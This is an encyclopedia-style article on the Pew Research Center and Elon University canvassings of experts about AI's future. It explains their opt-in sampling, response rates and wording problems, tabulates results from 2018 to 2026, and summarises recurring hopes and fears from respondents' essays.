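# The Pew Research Center and Elon University expert canvassings on AI and the future of humans

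## How the canvassings are run and who answers them

Since 2004 Elon University, a private university in North Carolina, has repeatedly asked a large hand-built list of technologists, academics and commentators how digital technology will change human life. Until 2023 it worked with the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation best known for its opinion polls. Each round, which the organisers call a canvassing, is an online questionnaire sent to a chosen list, and its results describe only the people who replied. In the most familiar result, from summer 2018, 63% of respondents said that artificial intelligence would leave most people better off by 2030. A respondent is anyone who answered at least one question. The word is safer than "expert" because the invitations of the Pew years also went to interested members of the public.

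### Origins

The idea came from *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), in which the MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool gathered what people at the start of the twentieth century had expected the telephone to do to American life. Lee Rainie, then director of Pew's internet project, suggested that Elon do the same for the early internet. Pew put more than $30,000 into the search, according to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a communications professor at Elon, logged predictions from 1990 to 1995 with the help of 65 students. Their database holds more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people.

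Many of those people were still active, and the futurist Bruce Sterling encouraged Rainie to ask living experts for new predictions. The first invitation went out in September 2004 with 24 questions, and 1,286 people had answered by 1 November. They responded to prewritten predictions, some of which combined two claims, as Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* acknowledges. A respondent who thought that the internet would enlarge people's social networks but not raise trust had no clear way to answer.

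Rainie and Anderson have led the series ever since. Rainie retired from Pew in 2023 and became founding director of Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which was called the Imagining the Internet Center until 2024. The center says Pew no longer takes part. The leadership and much of the method carried over when the partnership ended.

The canvassings have not been numbered consistently. Pew counted canvassings, calling the summer 2018 round the 10th and the winter 2022–23 round the 16th. Elon called its first solo round, in autumn 2023, the 17th, but then began counting reports, so it labelled the 2025 publication the "51st report" and its successor the "52nd canvassing". One round can lead to many reports (a single questionnaire from mid-2016 produced six). By Pew's count, the latest round is about the 19th.

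### From the list to the published answer

For each round, the researchers start with a database of people they found for earlier studies, including some from the 1990–1995 archive, and add names to suit the topic. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) says that those invited to answer the 2018 questions on AI included AI researchers and business leaders at universities and technology companies, people active in internet governance, government staff, civil society groups, and graduate students with relevant publications, but it gives no rule for who qualifies. The Elon centre also lets anyone who feels qualified apply by e-mail.

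The list of invited experts has changed a lot recently. More than 1,000 of the 2,000-odd people invited in the winter of 2024–25 had joined the database in the preceding four months. A year later the list had doubled to 4,000-odd names, 2,000 of them added in the second half of 2025. For that round, which was about resilience, the organizers reached out to AI executives and critics and to scholars of resilience. Some of the differences in answers between rounds may come from these changes in who was invited.

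The organisers e-mail invitees a link to a web questionnaire and leave it open for five to eight weeks. They encourage invitees to share the link, so some respondents were never on the invitation list. Pew and Elon call this a snowball effect and describe it as small, or possibly small, but do not report how many respondents joined this way.

Most rounds start with closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, and end with an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words. In 2018, the closed question on AI was close to a forced choice between "better off" and "not better off", and 25 people declined to pick either. In 2024–25, the suggested response to the open-ended question was 500 to 1,000 words in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. The winter 2022–23 round reversed the order, with two open-ended questions before a closed one about mood.

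The order of the questions probably affects the essays. In 2024–25, respondents rated twelve human traits for improvement or decline before they reached the essay box, so they likely had those traits in mind as they wrote. Elon acknowledges the problem in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, its method page for the 2025–26 round. It left the answers to a question on eight "dimensions of resilience" out of that report but printed the wording because the question might have been on respondents' minds as they wrote.

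Respondents may sign their answers or stay anonymous, and in 2018 about half stayed anonymous. Anonymous respondents can describe their background, but readers can't check the description. The organisers lightly edit some answers for style and readability, and the reports give the most space to detailed answers. In 2025–26, 249 people wrote at least a sentence or two, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center says more than 160 wrote essays. For the two rounds of 2022–23, Elon also posted the complete sets of signed and unsigned answers, so readers can check how the reports selected from them.

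In the latest round, 197 essay writers also answered a question about whether they had used a language model to write. Of these, 74% said they had not used one, 19% said they had used one somewhat, and 7% said their use of one had made a significant difference.

### How many reply

The figures below come from the method pages for five rounds. The 2018 and 2025–26 pages are already named above. The other three are from Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* for summer 2022, its *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023) for the following winter, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* for 2024–25.

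| Round | Dates | People invited | Respondents | Ceiling on response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 4 July – 6 August 2018 | over 10,000 | 985 (979 counted for the AI question) | 9.9% |
| Summer 2022 | 29 June – 8 August 2022 | over 10,000 | 540 | 5.4% |
| Winter 2022–23 | 27 December 2022 – 21 February 2023 | over 10,000 | 305 | 3.1% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 December 2024 – 1 February 2025 | over 2,000 | 301 | 15.1% |
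| Winter 2025–26 | 26 December 2025 – 12 February 2026 | over 4,000 | 386 | 9.7% |

The last column is respondents divided by the round number of invitations. It is an upper limit on the response rate, because the organisers invited more people than the round number and some respondents came through a shared link. The figure rose from 3% to 15% because almost the same number of people replied (305 and 301) from a list about a fifth as long.

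### Who replies

Some respondents don't give their demographic details. In 2018, 519 of the 985 respondents filled in the demographic questions. In summer 2022, 342 of 540 gave their main area of interest, and the following winter 284 of 305 answered at least one demographic question. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports a location for 216 of the 328 respondents in the autumn 2023 round. The two latest rounds have locations for 225 and 269 people and no breakdown by occupation.

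| Round | In North America | Professors or teachers | Research scientists | Futurists or consultants | Technology developers or administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 70% | 33% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Summer 2022 | 73% | 37% | 15% | 15% | 7% |
| Winter 2022–23 | 72% | 37% | 15.5% | 18% | 6.5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 62% | 33% | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 64% | – | – | – | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | 62% | – | – | – | – |

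The typical respondent is a North American academic. People who build or run technology are a small minority. They made up 8% of the 519 in 2018 (about 40 people) and 6.5% in the winter of 2022–23 (at most 18 or 19). These labels are weak evidence of knowledge of AI, since respondents chose their own and the 2018 question asked about their "primary area of internet interest". In summer 2022, 75% of the 321 respondents who gave their gender were men.

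Elon University says that many of its most knowledgeable contributors have taken part year after year over two decades. This adds depth to the essays, but it also means that two rounds with similar results are not independent measures of expert opinion.

### Why there is no margin of error

In a probability sample, the researcher selects people at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The margin of error depends on this random selection, and measures how much the result would vary if the researcher repeated the draw many times. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, gives this as ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 interviews in its guidance on precision (AAPOR, 2016). The formula also gives 3.1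 points for the 979 respondents of 2018, but the figure is not a valid margin of error for the canvassing because they were not drawn at random.

A canvassing is an opt-in nonprobability sample, meaning that it consists of people who chose to answer and whose chances of selection are unknown. As Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, volunteers themselves determine how likely they are to take part. The researcher cannot work out those probabilities afterwards.

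AAPOR once called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", in a report quoted in Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026). Since 2015 its code has allowed measures of precision for such samples if researchers describe the underlying model and its assumptions, but it does not require such measures. Pew and Elon give none for the canvassings, which seems right. The usual model weights the sample to match known population totals, such as census figures for age and education, and no such totals exist for people who understand AI.

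More respondents would not solve the problem. A survey's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Variance comes from chance in who is sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias comes from a systematic difference between those who answer and those who do not, so a larger sample does not reduce it. If people who worry about AI are twice as likely to open the questionnaire, sending ten times as many invitations will bring in ten times as many of them, but their share of the respondents will stay the same.

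The standard example of how a self-selected sample can mislead is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine sent out 10 million ballots for the American presidential election, got 2.3 million back, and named the wrong winner. Its response rate of 23% was well above any in the table of rounds. Such a sample can also be right for years without anyone knowing why. Baker and colleagues note that the magazine had picked the winner correctly in every election from 1920 to 1932, which retellings often leave out.

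More recent evidence supports this. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reaches that result by comparing three panels of each kind, with nearly 30,000 American adults in all. Those were samples of the general public, though, so the figure does not apply to a list of specialists.

### How wide the uncertainty could be

The response rate and the answers received set limits on what share of all invitees would have given a particular answer. Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculate such limits for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. If *r* is the share of invitees who respond, *m* is the share of respondents who give the answer, and nothing is known about the nonrespondents, the share of all invitees who would give it lies between *m* × *r* (if no nonrespondents would) and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*)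 (if all of them would).

If exactly 10,000 people were invited in 2018, the roughly 600 who said "better off" and 350 who said "not better off" give an *r* of 0.095 and an *m* of 0.63. The optimists would be 6% of everyone invited if all 9,050 others would have said "not better off", and about 96% (9,650 people) if they would all have said "better off". A list ten times as long, with ten times as many replies split the same way, would give the same limits.

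This is a bound, not an estimate, since nobody believes that every invitee who didn't answer held the same view. The calculation also ignores link sharing, which meant that some of the 950 respondents were never among the 10,000 invitees. Respected polls have very wide bounds too. Dominitz and Manski apply the same arithmetic to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which had a response rate of about 1.4%, and get limits almost 99 points apart. Pollsters narrow the gap by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do and who share their age, education and so on, and they can check that assumption against election results. The canvassings have no such check, because even if we learn in 2030 whether the optimists were right, we still won't know what the other 9,000 invitees thought in 2018.

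In both the autumn 2023 and winter 2024–25 rounds, 38% of the people invited lived outside North America. Among respondents who gave a location, the shares were 38% and 37%, so willingness to reply seems not to have depended much on geography. This comparison cannot show whether it depended on hope or fear about AI, which is what matters for the canvassings' percentages.

### What the organisers claim

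The organisers do not dispute this. On their 2018 method page, they call the canvassing nonscientific and say its results are "not projectable" to anyone but the respondents. They add "opt-in" to the description on the pages for the next two Pew rounds in the table. Their stated aim is to collect reasoning. Pew wrote after the first round that the written answers were its most interesting product, and the Elon centre says its mission is to find and share diverse opinions and ideas.

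The titles of the reports are less careful. "Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy" (2020) and "Experts Doubt Ethical AI Will Be Broadly Adopted" (2021) read as findings about experts in general. An argument in an essay is no weaker for coming from a volunteer, because readers can judge it on its merits. But the essays are weaker evidence than the closed questions of how common a view is among people who know the field, because only 191 of the 301 respondents in 2024–25 wrote one.

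## What respondents chose: the percentages from 2018 to 2026

From 2018 to 2026 the organisers asked eight broad closed questions, each worded differently, about whether AI, or digital technology as a whole, would turn out well. The table shortens each question and sorts the answers into favourable and unfavourable, though some fit only roughly. In the first row, for example, "unfavourable" stands for "not better off". A dash means respondents had no such option.

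| Asked in | Question and horizon | Favourable | Unfavourable | Both equally | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Will AI leave most people better off? (2030) | 63% | 37% | – | – |
| Summer 2018 | Will technological change be mostly for the better? (next 50 years) | 72% | 25% | – | 3% |
| Summer 2020 | Will most AI systems follow ethical principles centred on the public good? (2030) | 32% | 68% | – | – |
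| Summer 2022 | Will AI's design let people easily control most tech-aided decisions? (2035) | 44% | 56% | – | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | Excited or concerned about digital developments? (2035) | 18% | 37% | 42% | 4% |
| Autumn 2023 | Excited or concerned about advances towards artificial general intelligence? (2040) | 16% | 37% | 39% | 7% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Will AI change being human for better or worse? (2035) | 16% | 23% | 50% | 11% |
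| Winter 2025–26 | Will most people be satisfied with AI's influence on their lives? (respondent's own time frame) | 31% | 32% | 33% | 4% |

### Two questions in one summer

The first row shows the best-known result. Pew Research Center attributes the 63% and 37% to all 979 respondents, but the two shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the 25 people who chose neither answer. Including them would lower the "better off" share to about 61%.

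The same questionnaire included a question about the next 50 years, to mark half a century since the first internet connection. In Pew Research Center's *Experts Optimistic About the Next 50 Years of Digital Life*, 72% of 530 respondents expected individuals' lives to change significantly and mostly for the better, 25% expected significant change mostly for the worse, and 3% expected no significant change. Another 42 people wrote an answer but declined to choose an option. According to the news release carried by Newswise (2019), the experts warned that the benefits would come only if people embraced reforms in cooperation, security, basic rights and economic fairness, a condition that none of the three options included.

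People from the same list of invitees, answering in the same summer, gave favourable shares that differed by nine points. The gap may be due to the longer horizon, the wider subject or the smaller number of respondents, which was little more than half as many.

### The 2018 question taken apart

Before the question, respondents read that analysts expected people to become even more dependent on AI. They then read two forecasts, one of "mostly positive results" in line with history and one of "widespread difficulties". A person can believe both forecasts, because a technology can have both effects, as cars did.

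Each answer combined two claims. Respondents who chose "better off" also had to agree that AI would enhance human capacities and empower people. Those who chose "not better off" had to agree that AI would reduce people's autonomy and agency so much that most people would be no better off. Someone who expected AI to make most people healthier and richer while taking decisions out of their hands agreed with half of each answer. Someone who expected people to stay in charge of their lives but lose income to automation had no accurate answer to choose. Some of the prewritten predictions of 2004 also combined separate claims.

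The choice between two outcomes also hid how sure respondents were. The organisers asked which outcome was "most likely", which meant any chance above 50%. The published 63% is the share of respondents who chose the optimistic outcome, and it is consistent with very different average estimates of the chance that most people would be better off. If the optimists all put that chance at 55% and the pessimists all put it at 10%, the average would be 0.63 × 55% + 0.37 × 10%, or about 38%. If the optimists put it at 90% and the pessimists at 45%, the average would be about 73%.

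Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, reported that 63% were "hopeful" that most individuals would be mostly better off. People can hope for things they think unlikely, so this is weaker than the statement respondents chose. The word may have come from the follow-up question, where respondents could describe a "hope or fear". Pew Research Center also wrote that 44% "hope or expect" the favourable outcome in the 2022 question on control, though neither option mentioned hope.

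The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, objected to the forecasting itself. He told the organisers that the right question was what people would choose to do, not what would happen, though he still thought a good outcome more likely than not.

"Not better off" covers two futures, one in which most people are worse off and one in which they are about as well off as before. The headline of Kelleher's (2018) article in Fortune magazine, *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, mentions only the first and presents a prediction as a worry. The article later uses the correct wording, "not be better off", but it calls the respondents "AI experts", although few of them built or ran technology. It also reports the 63% as hopeful that "people" will be better off, leaving out the word "most", which was in the question.

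The 37% who chose "not better off" in 2018 could include many people who expected no overall decline. Probably few of them expected AI to make no difference, since only 3% chose "no significant change" in the 50-year question and 6% chose "little to no change" in 2025. But half of the 2025 respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, and anyone with that view in 2018 would, strictly speaking, have belonged in the "not better off" group.

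### Ethics, control and mood, 2020 to 2023

The next two AI questions also had only two answers, and both times the majority chose the more pessimistic one. In Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), 602 people responded in summer 2020, and 68% said no when asked whether most AI systems would employ ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. That standard is demanding enough that a respondent who expected companies to treat customers decently while working mainly for profit would also have said no, so not every no was a prediction of unethical AI. The organisers also asked whether quantum computing would help to create ethical AI over the next decade. Of the 551 people who answered, 49% called it likely and 51% unlikely.

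Pew and Elon sent out the question on control in summer 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents said whether, by 2035, the designers of smart machines, bots and AI systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. The 56% who said no include anyone who expected people to have control only with effort, or over fewer than half of those decisions. Because the question was about design rather than behaviour, someone who expected well-designed controls that hardly anyone would use could have said yes.

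The following winter, respondents had five options for the first time in this period. Pew Research Center found that 42% were equally excited and concerned about the developments they foresaw by 2035, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Another 2% felt neither, and 2% expected no real change. The question covered digital technology in general. Respondents had just written about the best and then the worst changes they expected, which may have led some of them to answer that they were equally excited and concerned.

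The organisers came closest to repeating a question in autumn 2023, when they asked respondents how they felt about advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Rainie and Anderson report that 39% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Each share had moved by at most three points since the earlier question, which is seven or eight people out of about 250. The results show no sign of a swing in mood during ChatGPT's first year, but they don't prove that it held steady, because the question's subject and time horizon had changed.

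### AI by 2040

The autumn 2023 round had the most closed questions of any in the period. About 250 respondents judged whether AI's impact by 2040 would be more positive or more negative in each of 25 areas of life. More than half gave the same answer in 13 of those areas.

| More negative than positive | Share | More positive than negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 79% | Healthcare | 78% |
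| Reducing wealth inequalities | 70% | Transportation | 77% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | Day-to-day work tasks | 72% |
| Warfare | 61% | Shopping | 72% |
| Basic human rights | 54% | Overall economic performance | 61% |
| Civility in society | 52% | Environmental protection | 52% |
| | | Colleges and universities | 51% |

Respondents mostly expected AI to improve services and the economy and to damage rights, politics and the distribution of wealth. On work, 72% expected a positive effect on daily tasks, but only 27% expected one on opportunities for employment, and 43% expected a negative one. Opinion was almost evenly divided on physical and mental health (30% positive, 32% negative) and on civic life (32% positive, 31% negative). For primary and secondary schools, 49% expected a positive effect. On spiritual life, 27% expected little or no impact, by far the highest such share for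 any subject.

The published results contain some errors. The row for criminal justice adds up to 128%. Its "far more negative" figure, 42%, is the same as in the row above, on politics, and was probably copied from there; 14% would make the row add up to 100%. The healthcare row adds up to 107%. The worst error is in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts’ answers to questions about AI’s impact on individuals and society*, where the chart descriptions swap positive and negative for many items, so that 79% appear to expect AI to be good for privacy. The summary at the foot of the same page gives the correct direction.

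Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) also writes that "most experts" were more concerned than not about personal relationships, employment and criminal justice. Respondents who gave negative answers were the largest group on each topic, but not a majority, at 47%, 43% and about 40% respectively.

Two further questions dealt with AGI. Forty-five per cent of respondents thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and 49% thought it unlikely. Forty-eight per cent thought it likely that AGI "could pose" an existential risk to humanity at some point, probably after 2040, and 46% thought it unlikely. The 48% took the risk seriously but did not necessarily expect a catastrophe, because a statement that AGI likely "could" pose a risk is easy to accept.

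### Being human in 2035

For the April 2025 report, the organisers asked how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade, including how people act, what they value and how they see themselves. Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure. Another 23% expected change to be mostly for the worse for most people in the world, and 16% expected it to be mostly for the better. Little or no change was expected by 6%, and 5% did not know.

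Respondents then rated twelve human traits. The table shows the Imagining the Digital Future Center's results, omitting the 2% to 7% who answered "I don't know".

| Trait | More negative change | More positive change | Fairly equal | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
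| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's thinking) | 36% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |
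| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 25% | 3% |

No trait has a clear majority in either direction. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* attributes the three positive results to "pluralities", meaning the largest group but not a majority. For the nine negative traits, it reports without that qualification that the experts predicted mostly negative change, though only 36% did so for metacognition.

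Averaged over the twelve traits, 41% of respondents expected more negative change and 23% expected a fairly equal mix. On the overall question, asked a few minutes earlier, 23% expected more negative change and 50% a fairly equal mix. These answers are compatible, because a person who expects some traits to improve and others to decline can reasonably expect a mix overall. Still, a journalist could have used the same questionnaire to report either that experts had balanced expectations or that they were pessimistic.

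Respondents agreed more about the size of the change. Of those surveyed, 38% expected the change for digitally connected people to be "deep and meaningful" and 23% expected it to be "fundamental, revolutionary", a total of 61%. Another 31% expected moderate change, and 8% expected minor change or none.

### AI's role, satisfaction and resilience

The latest expert canvassing results were published in April 2026. Between then and October, the centre added only surveys of the American public to its list of reports. In the canvassing, 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in 10 to 20 years. The question did not cover whether this would be good or bad, so enthusiasts and critics could both choose the first option.

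Asked about the time they had chosen, 19% of respondents expected that AI would by then "influence, guide or control" nearly all human activity and decisions, and 37% expected it to do so for most. The total of 56% happens to match the share who gave the unfavourable answer about control in 2022, but this question also covers influence without control, such as a map app suggesting a route.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that respondents split almost evenly on how satisfied most people will be with AI's influence over their lives. Thirty-one per cent expected most people to be mostly satisfied or more satisfied than dissatisfied, 32% expected more dissatisfaction, and 33% expected an equal amount of both. Ten per cent expected most people to be very resilient in adjusting to AI, 43% somewhat resilient, 36% a little resilient and 9% not at all resilient.

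*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) lists the 45% with low expectations first, under the label "Resilience worries", and the larger group second. Unlike the full results, its summary gives 33% satisfied and 31% dissatisfied, which reverses a tiny difference, and puts the 13% at "20-30 years" instead of 10 to 20. The full results are the better source because they list every option.

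### From 63% to 16%

The 2018 question was about whether people would be better off, while the 2025 question was about what kind of people they would be, so the difference between 63% and 16% does not show that optimism fell by three-quarters. Someone who expected AI to make people richer and shallower could have given the favourable answer in 2018 and the unfavourable one in 2025 without changing their mind.

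The number of answer options also rose from two to five. The target year moved from 2030 to 2035, and the forecast period shortened from twelve years to ten. The respondents differed too, because the 2025 invitations went to a much shorter list, and about half the people on it were newly added.

Excluding the 2025 respondents who did not take a side leaves 16 out of 39, or 41%, for the better. That figure is still not comparable with the 63% from 2018, because the excluded respondents might not have split the same way as the others if forced to choose. Under the 2018 wording, the 6% who expected little change belong with "not better off". The remaining 55% could have gone either way, so a forced choice might have produced anything from 16% to 71% for "better off", a range that includes the 2018 figure.

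The same calculation for all eight questions in the first table gives 63%, 74%, 32%, 44%, 33%, 30%, 41% and 49%. The questions differ too much for these figures to be credible evidence that optimism collapsed between 2018 and 2020 or recovered strongly from autumn 2023 to early 2026. The answer options alone matter a great deal. "Equally" was the most popular answer in all four broad questions that offered it, so adding it in 2018 would probably have cut the 63% even if every respondent had held the same views.

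A majority of respondents gave the favourable answer to each of the two questions in 2018. Unfavourable answers have been more common on all six questions since, though by only one percentage point on the last. Respondents probably became somewhat more pessimistic, but the shift may also reflect a change in what the organisers asked about, since questions on ethics and loss of control tend to draw more negative answers than a question on whether life will improve. The table can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show how much of the shift, if any, came from growing pessimism.

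### What would have made a trend measurable

To measure a trend, the organisers would have had to ask a stable panel the same question, with the same options, each time. They would also have had to choose between asking about a fixed date and asking about a fixed number of years ahead. Asking about 2030 every time would show how views of that date change as it approaches. Asking about "twelve years from now" would show whether people at different times are equally hopeful about the future.

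With a panel, researchers can follow the same people over time. If 80 of 500 members moved from "better off" to "not better off" and 30 moved the other way, the net change would be 50 people, or ten percentage points. The panel might still be more optimistic or more worried than experts in general, but much of that bias would cancel out when comparing its answers over time, provided that members who dropped out had changed their minds in much the same way as those who stayed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a panel of AI experts led from the Forecasting Research Institute.

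Elon could still measure part of a trend, because many of its contributors have answered its canvassings for years. It could send the 2018 question, word for word, to the 2018 respondents whose addresses it still has. It could also randomly assign half of the next round's respondents the 2018 wording and the other half the 2025 wording. Comparing their answers would show how much of the drop from 63% to 16% the change in wording could explain.

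## What respondents wrote: recurring hopes, fears and remedies

In the essays, respondents could give their reasons and also reject the question. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, gave an answer in 2018 that the forced choice on AI could not record. He wrote that both halves of the choice would come true, with algorithms enhancing people's abilities and also diminishing their autonomy. He considered it a separate question whether people would be better off, and thought that depended on whether the public made companies respect that autonomy.

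### Fears, hopes and remedies in 2018

Anderson and colleagues found some worry about the future in a clear majority of the 2018 answers. They list the five concerns that respondents mentioned most often:

- Loss of agency: people leave important decisions to automated tools without knowing how the tools work or having any say in them.
- Data abuse: companies seeking profit and governments seeking power own most AI systems and use them to watch and steer people.
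- Job loss: automation widens economic divides and could lead to social upheaval, including populist uprisings.
- Dependence: people who rely on machines lose the ability to think, act and deal with others without them.
- Mayhem: autonomous weapons, cybercrime and disinformation cost lives and destabilise societies.

Respondents' hopes centred on health care, where they expected better diagnosis and treatment, help for older people and public-health programmes built on large collections of data. Some also expected long-awaited changes in education. The remedies, which were much vaguer than the fears, fell into three groups: closer cooperation across borders, policies that direct AI towards the common good (with some new form of regulation and certification), and economic and political reforms to help people "race with the robots".

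Respondents who saw similar dangers could expect different outcomes. Erik Brynjolfsson thought AI could virtually eliminate global poverty, greatly reduce disease and bring better education to almost everyone, but could also concentrate wealth and power and produce more horrifying weapons. He thought the good outcome was more likely than not, though he explained in his published answer only what AI makes possible, not why people would choose to use it well.

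Marina Gorbis, executive director of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, expected more inequality and surveillance unless the political economy and the rules on data changed significantly. She also argued that people who program their surroundings end up programming themselves, because machines deal best with standardised behaviour. As a result, she thought, they lose the ambiguity that is the essence of being human. Brynjolfsson and Gorbis both thought the outcome depended on political choices, but they differed over how likely the right ones were.

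Brian Behlendorf, then head of the Hyperledger blockchain project, wrote that AI might concentrate power because better AI needs more data, and personal data is expensive, which gives the advantage to those who are already rich. He said the benefits of computer networks had spread more widely because the price of components fell equally fast for everyone.

### Who will be in control: the answers of 2022

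The summer 2022 canvassing asked whether people would easily control most technology-aided decisions, and Pew Research Center lists the most common reasons for each answer. Respondents who said no argued that the companies and governments behind the main platforms have little incentive to give users more control. They also thought that people value convenience and rarely use the controls they already have. Finally, they considered the systems too complex for users to direct, and said that sometimes even the makers don't understand them.

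Those who said yes argued that earlier technologies had eventually benefited most people, and that regulation, design ethics, social norms and digital literacy would catch up with AI too. They also expected companies to protect users' control in order to keep customers and public trust. Pew's third theme on this side was that people will have more control in some settings and less in others, which gives little reason to expect them to control most decisions.

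Both sides appealed to what customers want. Competition will give people control if they want it, but will take it away if they care more about convenience. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, offered evidence that people prefer convenience. They once learned to write precise queries for databases on CD-ROM, and now they shout a few words at a smart speaker and mostly accept what they get. They can override a search engine's defaults, but they don't. His examples count against the argument that competition will give people control over everyday decisions, but they are weaker evidence about serious ones. The digital strategist Jon Lebkowsky expected people to keep control of those, because anyone able to develop AI knows how hard human judgment is to replace.

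Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Alejandro Pisanty, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, disagreed about governments. Rotenberg predicted that within a decade, laws would set high standards for human oversight, transparency and accountability, and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. Pisanty saw government and business as the two obstacles to human agency. He expected them to cooperate and struggle over the technology, with citizens having very little influence. Rotenberg's forecast therefore depends on governments enforcing the new laws even when they would like to use the same systems themselves.

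J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, thought the important question was which humans would be in control and whether anyone would hold them accountable for failures. Humans would still be in control if a few companies controlled every system.

### The best and worst changes by 2035

*Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital Life by 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) sorts the answers from the winter of 2022–23 into five areas of life.

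| Area | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred development | Profit and power drive design, and products come out before thorough testing | Better medicine, education and transport, and personal digital assistants |
| Human rights | Surveillance, harassment, and job losses that increase poverty | New ways to speak up, organise and reach resources |
| Knowledge | Disinformation and distraction drown out facts, and cognitive skills decline | Trusted news sources recover, and verified facts become easy to find |
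| Health and well-being | Loneliness, anxiety and depression | A revolution in health care |
| Connections, governance and institutions | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, runaway systems and growing distrust | New norms and rules that encourage social behaviour |

The symmetry arises because the organisers asked for both the best and the worst changes and named these five areas in the question. The 79% figure above the list of harms is the share of respondents who said in the closed question that they were at least as concerned as excited, not the share who described those harms.

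Some respondents feared for humanity's survival. Anderson and Rainie compare their fears with a statement by technology leaders and AI specialists that placed the "risk of extinction" from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came out in May 2023, three months after the questionnaire closed, so these respondents were not repeating it.

### Identity, thinking and purpose

In the following rounds, the essays shifted from how AI might change society to how it might change people's characters. On his website, downes.ca, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes quotes the five themes of the autumn 2023 round: people will have to reimagine what it means to be human, societies must restructure or replace entrenched systems, AI could greatly enfeeble humanity, people are both the problem and the solution, and key benefits will arise.

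The main essay question of 2024–25, which opens the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I*, was about how people would behave, what they would value and how they would see themselves. On identity, Juan Ortiz Freuler, a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California, argued that institutions increasingly use statistical predictions to decide who gets services and opportunities. He wrote that they then treat a person as a set of data points, which weakens the idea of the autonomous individual on which law and politics rest.

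Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, predicted that people will let AI systems reason for them because most find mental effort unpleasant, and that their own ability to reason will weaken from lack of use. He drew the claim about mental effort from psychological research. Nell Watson, an AI ethics specialist, similarly argued that human partners, who require effort and compromise, could seem needlessly difficult next to artificial companions tuned to a person's needs. On the sense of purpose, Rainie told Elon University that many respondents expected people to find it demoralising to see AI surpass them in some fundamental kinds of intelligence.

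A few respondents raised the possibility that AI could have the opposite effects. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked whether social bots could serve as training wheels for people's social skills. Rabia Yasmeen imagined AI agents doing up to six hours of digital chores a day, leaving people more time for spiritual and emotional life.

The tone of the essays is a poor guide to the balance of opinion among respondents. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, an "overwhelming majority" of the essay writers concentrated on potential problems, but half of all respondents to the same questionnaire expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure. Gloomier respondents may have been more likely to write essays, or people with balanced expectations may have thought warnings were more useful than reassurance.

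### Institutions before grit

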